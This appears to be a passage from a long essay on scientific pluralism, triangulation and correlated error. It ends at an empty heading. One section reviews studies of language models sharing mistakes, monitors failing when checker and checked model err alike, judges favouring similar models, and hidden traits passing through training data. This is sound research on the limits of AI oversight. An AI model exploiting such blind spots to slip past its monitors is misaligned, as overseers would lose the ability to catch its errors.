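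Critics questioned different parts of this picture. Thelma Rowell watched forest baboons in Uganda and reported that females formed the stable core of the troop while males came and went. Jeanne Altmann, who had a degree in mathematics, pointed out in 1974 that many observers wrote down whatever caught their attention, which favours large animals and dramatic events such as fights. She recommended watching each animal for a fixed time, whatever it was doing, and this became a standard method. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy saw female langurs in India seek out males from outside their troop. She proposed that they were protecting their infants, because a male is less likely to kill an infant he might have fathered.

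Nobody repeated Bateman's experiment for more than sixty years, until Patricia Gowaty and colleagues did so in 2012 and found a flaw in its method. Bateman had identified each fly's parents by the visible mutations it inherited, but flies that inherited a mutation from each parent often died before anyone could count them. This biased the count of who had mated with whom.

Rowell, Altmann and Hrdy were women in a field that men had dominated, but it is hard to tell how much that mattered, because field studies were also getting longer and evolutionary biologists were paying more attention to the interests of individual animals. In the 1950s Japanese primatologists, most of them men, had already discovered that a female monkey's rank depends on her mother's. They had learned to recognise every animal in a group, which few Western observers did at the time. Different training and habits of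 observation were therefore enough to reveal some of what others had missed.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Critics can't argue for a theory that nobody has imagined. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out the alternatives, which is a good reason only if they have thought of all the serious ones.

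Suppose scientists give each of four known theories a 20% chance of being true and leave 20% for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then rules out three of the four. If the unknown theories could explain the result as well as the surviving theory does, the surviving theory's chance rises only to 50%. Scientists who forgot about the unknown theories would put it at 100%.

Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives to their theories that the evidence of the time would have supported about as well and that later scientists took seriously. His examples are the theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. One objection is that far more scientists are now looking for alternatives. Stanford replies that peer review and competition for grants have made science more conservative, so the larger number may not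 help much.

Preserving old rival theories doesn't solve this problem unless work on them leads to new ideas. Stanford's argument is a better reason to support people who invent theories than to preserve existing ones. It also can't show which of today's theories have unknown rivals.

### Tolerance, interaction and unification

In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), the philosopher Hasok Chang distinguishes two kinds of benefit from having several systems of scientific practice. Some come from merely tolerating them, since another system may survive if one fails, and different systems may suit different purposes. Others require the systems to interact. Scientists and engineers can combine systems, as satellite navigation does with Newtonian mechanics, quantum physics and relativity. Scientists can borrow results from another system, as Lavoisier did when he used a gas that Priestley had discovered and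 interpreted in terms of phlogiston. They can also make the systems compete.

Rival schools expose each other's assumptions only when they interact. Two schools that ignore each other still give a field a fallback if one approach fails, but neither learns what it is taking for granted.

Interaction is harder when the systems have little in common. Scientists also have good reasons to prefer a single theory that covers many facts. Newton explained falling bodies and orbiting planets with the same laws, and a single machine-learning design that handles text, images and proteins has a similar appeal. Longino doubts that simplicity and broad scope are signs of truth in every context. She contrasts them with virtues she finds in feminist writing about science, such as novelty and a willingness to recognise different kinds of causes. But a unified theory makes some mistakes easier to find, because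 a false assumption in one area can cause a contradiction in another.

When two approaches contradict each other, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was probably too young for evolution to have worked as slowly as Darwin supposed. The conflict was real, but Darwin revised his theory unnecessarily, because Kelvin's figure was much too low.

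### Whether a critic needs a rival theory

In 1895, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry questioned an assumption in Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age. Kelvin had assumed that heat flows through the Earth's interior no more easily than through the rocks at its surface. Perry used Kelvin's own physics to show that if the interior carries heat better, the same surface measurements are compatible with an age of billions of years. Similarly, Altmann criticised how people observed baboons but did not propose a rival account of baboon society.

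So a good critic can expose an assumption without having a working alternative. But Perry had a reason to look for a mistake in a calculation that most physicists trusted, because its result conflicted with geology and biology. The Brownian case is different, because Perrin needed a prediction from the kinetic theory to know what to measure. A field can therefore expect skilled critics to find some of its errors, particularly in its methods and calculations, but some tests may not be possible until someone develops a rival in detail.

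Developing a rival theory takes a lot of work, so a pluralist needs some way to exclude hopeless ones. The philosopher Mary Hesse asked Feyerabend why, on his view, scientists shouldn't go back to Aristotle or to voodoo for criticism of modern science. Feyerabend replied that progress had often come from reviving old ideas. The idea that the Earth moves seemed ridiculous for centuries before Copernicus revived it. Feyerabend would not exclude any theory permanently, and he eventually dropped even his early requirement that a useful rival fit the known facts. As *Feyerabend's Theoretical Pluralism* (2021) explains, he thought even apparently false and unsuccessful theories could help scientists evaluate others.

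Copernicus revived a discarded idea, but his case doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers can't work on everything, and Miriam Solomon's *Social Empiricism* (2001) offers a stricter test for choosing which ideas to pursue. Each programme must have some empirical success of its own and should receive effort roughly in proportion to that success. Continental drift passed this test long before geologists accepted it, since it explained why fossils and rocks matched across oceans. Solomon thinks a community should settle on a single theory only when that theory has all the empirical successes.

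Her test suits established programmes better than new ones, which may have no successes yet. A judge who applied it strictly might have given little support to Copernicus's system before Kepler improved it. A community can allow for this by asking less of a new idea before hearing it than before giving it a large research budget, since a hearing may take an afternoon and a research programme takes up whole careers.

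### Dissent for hire

Even listening to dissent can do harm when someone has paid for it. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry funded scientists to make the link between smoking and disease still seem controversial. Some of the same scientists later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change.

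A company can create doubt without faking data, as James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed by adding a propagandist to the kind of network model that Zollman used. Suppose method B succeeds 55% of the time and method A 50%. A company that sells A pays for 20 honest studies of B, with ten trials each, and publishes only those with four successes or fewer. About five will qualify by chance. Under Bayes's rule, each of these multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.67 or less, so five of them reduce the odds to less than a seventh of their original value. All 20 studies together would typically have multiplied the odds by about 55.

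Diversity of methods can make it easier for companies to influence research. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argued in 2017 that when researchers already use different methods, a company can fund those whose methods happen to favour its product, without hiding any results. Those researchers then publish more and train more students. In Holman and Bruner's example, companies that made drugs for irregular heartbeats supported researchers who tested whether the drugs made patients' heartbeats more regular. The drugs did, but a large trial later found that some of them increased deaths.

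Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent is harmful when, among other things, it violates accepted standards of evidence and protects producers at the public's expense. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann answer that such criteria don't reliably separate bad dissent from good, so using them risks silencing legitimate critics.

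Longino's conditions help somewhat because they also apply to dissenters. A company that repeats an objection after others have answered it is no longer responding to criticism. Requiring companies to register studies in advance and publish all the results would also prevent the selective publication in the example, though it wouldn't stop a company from choosing which methods to fund.

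## Whether different methods and models make the same mistakes

Rival methods are also useful when they agree. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed about a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a mole. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky, the light from hot bodies and radioactive decay, and they all lay between roughly 6.0 and 7.5 times 10²³. Every method relied on some doubtful assumption, but the assumptions were different, so it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all led to nearly the same wrong number.

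Philosophers and social scientists use the term "triangulation" for testing one conclusion by several methods whose errors have different sources. It works only if the sources really are different, which is often hard to check.

### Agreement between imperfect methods

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins proposed triangulating with several mathematical models that simplify nature in different ways. Every model of a natural population leaves things out, so a biologist can't tell from one model whether a result reflects nature or the simplifications. If several different models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he used three different models to derive the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions.

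In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments and experiments and warned that methods can seem independent when they aren't. For example, many models of the 1960s and 1970s implied that natural selection between groups of animals is too weak to matter. The biologist Michael Wade found in 1978 that these models shared assumptions that weakened group selection. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before founding new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection could act on. In Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection had produced large effects.

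Wimsatt's warning is most useful when researchers understand how their methods work, and often they don't. In the 1890s W. E. B. Du Bois wanted to sort the Black households of Philadelphia's Seventh Ward by income, but had no written accounts. He could ask the family, look up average pay for their occupations, estimate how much working time they had lost, or judge from the house and the rent. He doubted all four methods, so he based each estimate on at least three of them.

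Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, treat Du Bois's procedure as a vote between methods. They ask whether such a vote helps someone who doesn't know which method to trust. In one of their hardest cases, three methods choose between four income brackets. One method is always right, the other two guess at random, and the researcher can't tell which is which. A researcher who picks one method and sticks with it is right half the time:

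1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

A researcher who takes a vote is right 9/16 of the time. In 7/16 of cases, at least one guesser agrees with the good method, and the vote is right. In 6/16, all three methods disagree, and the researcher picks one of their answers at random, which is right a third of the time. In the other 3/16, the two guessers agree on a wrong bracket and outvote the good method.

Heesen and colleagues prove that voting keeps its advantage with any larger number of guessers, and also when the good method is only somewhat better than chance. But the gain can be tiny, as in one example where the chance of a right answer rises from 40/144 to 41/144. If every method is independently more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the chance that the vote is right approaches 1 as the number of methods grows.

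In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects to guessing when the methods disagree and recommends withholding judgement instead. The Philadelphia example supports him. When at least two of the three methods agree, their shared answer is right 70% of the time, but a guess after a three-way split is right only 33% of the time. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, always answering averages 1/8 of a point, while withholding judgement after a three-way split averages 1/4.

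Both versions assume that the guessers make their mistakes independently, and Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. Suppose one guesser in their example sometimes copies the other. Whenever it does, the two outvote the good method, and the vote is right only a quarter of the time. If copying happens more than one time in five, the researcher would do better to pick a single method at random. Heesen and colleagues suggest treating two methods as one if they almost always give the same answer, but a researcher may not notice copying that happens only one time in five.

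### The arithmetic of shared error

For methods that estimate a quantity, a short formula gives the cost of shared error. Suppose *n* methods are equally accurate, each has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates has an error with variance

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent errors the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. The *n* methods are therefore worth only

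*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones.

| Number of methods | Worth at *r* = 0 | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

As *n* grows, the value approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of methods is worth more than two independent ones. A researcher with ten such methods would gain very little from ninety more like them, but would gain a full method's worth from one with unrelated errors.

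The formula applies to errors that scatter around the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the methods share, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain. If other gastroenterologists had repeated Palmer's ulcer study with the same stain, they would probably have confirmed its result.

### Teams that worked apart

Astronomers took unusual care to avoid shared errors when they made the first image of a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but its measurements are so sparse that many images fit them. In 2018 the collaboration divided its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their results with each other. Two teams used a long-established algorithm that builds up an image from bright points. The other two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and has plausible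 properties, such as smoothness. All four teams produced a ring of about the same size, brighter on its southern side. The collaboration then tested its software on simulated data from objects of other shapes, including a disc with no hole, to check that the methods didn't produce rings where there were none.

The teams worked in isolation, so they could not copy one another, and their different algorithms protected them from a flaw in any one program. But all four teams used the same observations, and theory had led most astronomers to expect a ring. A second set of observations, made in 2018 with an additional telescope in Greenland, showed a ring of the same size, which dealt with part of this problem.

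Teams that analyse the same data don't always agree. Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The teams' expertise and earlier beliefs did not readily explain the differences. Anyone who read only one analysis would have been too confident in its result. The 29 analyses together are a better guide, but a flaw in the shared data would have affected them all.

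Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) tested whether independence makes published findings more reliable. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with a large automated programme of experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers 45.5% more often. Among the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those from centralized communities, whose papers shared authors and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than those that separate teams had reached by more varied methods.

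This is the most direct evidence that several papers from one circle of researchers support a claim less strongly than the same number from separate teams. But it is a correlation, and centralized communities may also study different kinds of question. The automated programme was also a single method with its own errors, so some claims may have failed because the check was wrong.

### How often language models share mistakes

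Companies now use language models to grade, filter and monitor the output of other language models. They often choose a checker from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. The other leaderboard had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions. When two models were both wrong on it, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

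Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of the mistakes on a question and two others attract 15% each. Two people answering independently would choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to being right. But tempting options can't explain the agreement between every pair of models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

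Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar they are. The measure is

*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and *c*ₑ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Independent models score 0. Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

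Faulty questions may account for part of this trend. In 2024, researchers who checked MMLU, a test that both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards draw on, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained an error, such as unclear wording or a wrong marked answer. When the marked answer is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors. But faulty questions probably don't explain the whole trend. They should mostly be among the questions that the fewest models get right, and Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on those than on the others.

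Models also share mistakes about obscure facts. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four got 172 of them wrong. If the models had been equally accurate and their errors independent, each would have had to get 49% of the questions wrong, almost the rate expected from random guessing, to produce that many shared errors.

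Models can share a weakness without making identical mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly due to the test's design, since 58% of the questions come with pictures and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the weakness has persisted in newer models.

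Many of these failures were lapses that a second attempt could correct, rather than mistakes that a model makes every time. Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and estimated how models would do with four attempts at each question. The five best models got at least one of the 16 attempts right in every group, but got all 16 right in only 86% of groups on average.

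### One model checking another

Shared mistakes do most harm when one model checks another, because nobody gets a warning when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens:

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate lowers it to 4.2%.

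Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 openly available models to tell whether a model treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between models from different product lines (0.26) than between models from the same line (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9% for pairs from different lines and 9.8% for pairs from the same line. With another type of classifier, pairs from different lines did slightly worse. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so someone who needs one model to check another would gain more from testing particular pairs than from choosing a different developer.

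Models that make similar mistakes also grade each other generously. Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to mark free-text answers. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

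Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger model usually improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. In those cases, the weaker model could correctly answer some questions that the stronger one got wrong.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models might share mistakes because they have the same architecture, because they learned from the same data, because some learned from other models' outputs, or because they are accurate. Only the effect of architecture bears on whether machine learning relies too much on one model family, and it is hard to isolate. Even measuring how much two models differ is hard. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), 59% of the variation in a diversity score across 703 pairs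 of models came from traits of individual models, such as the length and style of their answers. A model that gives long answers can therefore seem different from all the others even if it makes the same mistakes.

Accuracy predicts shared mistakes even after controlling for other factors, but its importance varies between leaderboards. On Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement on mistakes, while having the same developer added 2.2. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added about 1.4 points and a shared developer added 6.6. Accurate models may err alike because they are all learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve.

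Kim and colleagues also found that sharing an architecture added 7.6 points. This is only indirect evidence about model families, because the study's architecture categories, such as Llama and Qwen2, are nearly all versions of the transformer. Many models in the same category are also adaptations of the same original model, so they share training as well as design.

The evidence about training data is clearest for image recognition. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that convolutional networks of many designs made very similar mistakes after training on the same pictures. Even a recurrent network designed to imitate the primate visual system behaved much like a standard one. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues (2021) compared image models that differed in their settings, architecture, training method or data. The more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. They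 combined two models that were each about 76.5% accurate and reached 83.4% accuracy.

Language models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. Goel and colleagues found that this similarity rose more steeply with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions than in models without that training, perhaps because developers use similar sets of instructions.

A model that learns to copy another's answers will copy some of its mistakes. It may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Researchers seldom know which commercial models have learned from which others, so this cause of shared mistakes is the hardest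 to measure.

Goel and colleagues tested whether architecture affects which mistakes a model makes. They compared Falcon Mamba, a state-space model, with a Falcon transformer from the same developer and with Llama and Mistral transformers.

| Pair of models | *κ* before instruction training | *κ* after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and other developers' transformers (average) | 0.014 | 0.062 |
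| Falcon transformer and other developers' transformers (average) | 0.033 | 0.166 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and later tuning, because Falcon Mamba resembles the Falcon transformer more than it resembles the other developers' transformers. But the table also suggests that architecture matters, because Falcon Mamba is less than half as similar to the other developers' transformers as the Falcon transformer is.

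The comparison can't settle the question because it covers only a few small models, and two models from the same developer may have learned from different data. The models also differ in accuracy, and less accurate models tend to have less in common with others. In Kim and colleagues' list, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer answered 41% of the questions correctly and its Mamba counterpart 34%.

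Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia made a cleaner comparison in 2024 by training state-space models and a transformer of the same size on the same data. The state-space models did as well or better on many tasks, but worse on those that required copying details from a text, such as finding one person's number in a long phone book. State-space models keep a running summary of fixed size, which can't hold every entry. A hybrid of the two designs beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. The researchers compared scores and did not measure how often the models failed on the same questions, but the phone-book results show that a change of architecture alone can produce a different weakness.

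Architecture therefore makes some difference, though probably less than training does. All these experiments compare deep networks only with each other, so they provide little evidence about how many of the same errors a less similar method would make.

### Combining models

Machine-learning researchers have long taken advantage of differences between models by combining them into ensembles. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby gave a simple formula for the benefit in 1995. If an ensemble predicts a number by averaging its members' predictions, then

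ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − average squared distance of members from the ensemble

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. An ensemble that averages their predictions gives 11, which is 3 away from each of them. Its squared error is the models' average squared error minus the square of that distance, or 10 − 9 = 1. If both models had predicted 14, averaging them would not have reduced the error. But disagreement doesn't help if it comes from making the models worse, because that raises their average error.

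In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced random forests, which combine decision trees deliberately trained in different ways. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and can choose from only a few randomly selected variables at each split. This makes a single tree a little less accurate, but the trees' errors become less correlated and the forest is usually more accurate.

Ensembles can also combine different kinds of method. In 2006, Netflix started a contest to predict film ratings. Two of the best methods were matrix factorization, which describes each viewer and film by a short list of numbers, and the restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. By Netflix's account, their typical errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 stars, and blending them reduced the error to 0.88. Both had learned from the same ratings, so the gain came from the difference in method. The gain was only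 about 1%, but the contest's million-dollar prize was for an improvement of 10%.

Combining language models has helped less than the number of models would suggest. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models worked out rough estimates of quantities. If their biases had been independent, pooling the estimates would have reduced the overall bias by a factor of 3.87. On the main set of questions, pooling did not reduce it at all. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula for shared error, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the models' errors.

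Average correlation can also hide how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and reports that all the models in a pool were wrong together on about 3% of questions, in both an easy set and a hard one. Voting can't recover the right answer to these questions, because no model in the pool gave it. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.1% for the easy set and 0.5% for the hard one. The paper warns that this calculation overstates the gap, and faulty questions could again account for some of the 3%. But the gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each provider, so it wasn't due only to companies entering several versions of the same model.

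### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Shared errors can make a group's decisions worse even when each member has good reason to adopt the shared method. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with a model of hiring. Two companies each want one employee. Each company ranks the candidates with either its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that would give both companies the same list. The companies then choose in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

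Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. In the model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan mainly study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5 for each company's evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, the evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

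| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of each company's hire | Average over both companies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 62.1 and 62.1 | 62.1 |
| One company | 63.8 with the algorithm, 61.4 without | 62.6 |
| Both companies | 61.8 and 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each company does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then hire slightly worse people on average than if neither had adopted it. The loss occurs when the algorithm wrongly ranks the middle candidate first and the first company hires that person. The second company is left to choose between the best and worst candidates, and the same faulty ranking puts the best above the worst only 68% of the time, compared with 76% for a separate evaluator. The companies together would do best if only one used the algorithm.

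The loss in this example is small and depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the companies' own evaluators. If it put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%, the two companies would do better by sharing it than by using their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for many kinds of ranking error, there is a range of accuracy in which sharing a better algorithm does harm, but their result doesn't imply that real algorithms fall within it.

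Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. As the theory predicts, companies that used language models were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen one. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several developers. The recent models' judgements were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

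Applicants can have different interests from companies. In one simulation, 20 companies each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the companies had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, each company hired one person. The applicants who found jobs got positions they liked better when all the companies used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

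## How machine learning narrowed to one model family

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, both companies adopt the same algorithm because each hires better with it, whatever the other does. Machine-learning researchers converged on transformers for similar reasons. In 2005 they could choose among several model families that were about equally accurate on many tasks. By 2022 transformers led the rankings for most work on text, images and speech.

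In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) use archives, publication records and 45 interviews to reconstruct how machine learning narrowed to one model family. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, a field in which one way of producing knowledge has displaced the others. They attribute it to how the field measured progress, who funded the work, and which methods could make use of bigger computers and datasets.

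### Rival camps and the first benchmarks

AI research started out diverse. After a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, its leading figures took different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules working together. All four practised symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules that people write. Frank Rosenblatt instead built an early neural network, the perceptron, which learned from examples.

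The camps had no agreed way to decide who was right. Some wanted a theory to resemble the brain, while others wanted it to resemble human thought or to be mathematically rigorous. Their computers could handle only small problems, and methods that solved these seldom worked on larger ones. The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the work through large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so they watched how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant-holders reacted. This diversity did little to expose mistakes, because the camps lacked shared standards and a habit of responding to one another, two of Longino's conditions for useful criticism.

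In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. The systems disappointed their buyers, and funding for AI collapsed. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a cheaper way to support speech recognition research. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings their programs had never processed, so that memorising old examples would not help. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

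Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a series of unseen states, such as the sounds in a word, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given stretch of audio. BBN won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, its model beat the rule-based system decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the contest settled years of argument over which approach worked better.

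Other branches of AI copied the format, which became known as benchmarking. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a score, usually some version of accuracy. At the main machine-learning conferences, a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publication.

### Several competitive families

Benchmarks coexisted with several model families for about 25 years before they narrowed the field, and each family had its period of popularity. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers favoured decision trees and Bayesian networks (maps of how variables affect one another's probabilities) because people could follow how these models reached an answer. Support vector machines took over in the mid-1990s because they were accurate and came with mathematical guarantees. In the 2000s they faced competition from Bayesian models that grow more complex as data accumulate. Neural networks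 competed throughout, and part of their appeal was their loose resemblance to the brain.

Koch and Peterson give two reasons why no family won. Data and computing power were scarce, which kept the families close in accuracy. Researchers also still cared about qualities other than accuracy. In 1984, Leslie Valiant published a theory of how a program could learn from a limited number of examples in a reasonable time. Vladimir Vapnik's theory favoured simple models. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers could credit a method for learning from little data even if a rival was more accurate with more data.

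This history fits Kuhn's argument that researchers spread across rival theories because their standards differ. It also suggests that a shared score does little to reduce diversity as long as the rivals' scores are close.

### The minority years of neural networks

Neural networks were out of favour for much of this history. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a single-layer perceptron can't learn certain simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Interest in neural networks collapsed and didn't revive until the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train networks with intermediate layers, which don't have this limitation. By 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used his networks to read cheques.

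But training neural networks was slow and often took several attempts, with no guarantee of finding the best solution. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred support vector machines or Bayesian models. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme that Hinton led.

With the chips and datasets of 2000, neural networks were a poor choice for many tasks, so the majority had not misread the evidence, unlike the unlucky researchers in Zollman's model. Neural networks became a good choice when chips and datasets improved, and by then some people already knew how to make them work. This is a real case of a community benefiting from work on a method that most of its members had good reason to avoid.

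This history doesn't prove that neural networks would have been abandoned for good without the few laboratories that kept working on them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists an invention of backpropagation in 1963 and two later reinventions, which suggests that someone would have found it again after a delay. One success also doesn't show how likely other neglected methods are to succeed. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the minority programmes of the same period that failed. Continuing the research took only a few laboratories and some long-term funding, far less than the near-even split that Kitcher's formula recommends for two methods with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3.

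### AlexNet and the relative decline of the rest

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Each program had five guesses per picture, and AlexNet missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its design closely resembled LeCun's network of 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable connection strengths instead of about 10,000. The team could train a network that large because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games.

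Koch and Peterson studied 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate the underlying rate of new papers on each approach and the dates when that rate changed significantly. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

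Koch and Peterson count flat output as decline because the field was growing so fast. In later data, the five conferences covered by *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A method with 200 papers in each year would have fallen from 8% of the total to 1%.

How much this matters depends on what the method needs to succeed. In Kitcher's basic model, a method's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it, not their share of the community, so a method with flat output would be no worse off. But if seriously challenging the leading method takes more people and computing power every year, a group that stays the same size falls further behind.

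The estimates also apply only to AI conferences, and seven of the 14 specialise in language or vision, where deep learning did especially well. In research that uses machine learning as a tool, *From inference to prediction* found that logistic regression was the technique mentioned most often over the whole period from 1990 to 2025, in 11% of papers.

### What benchmarks reward

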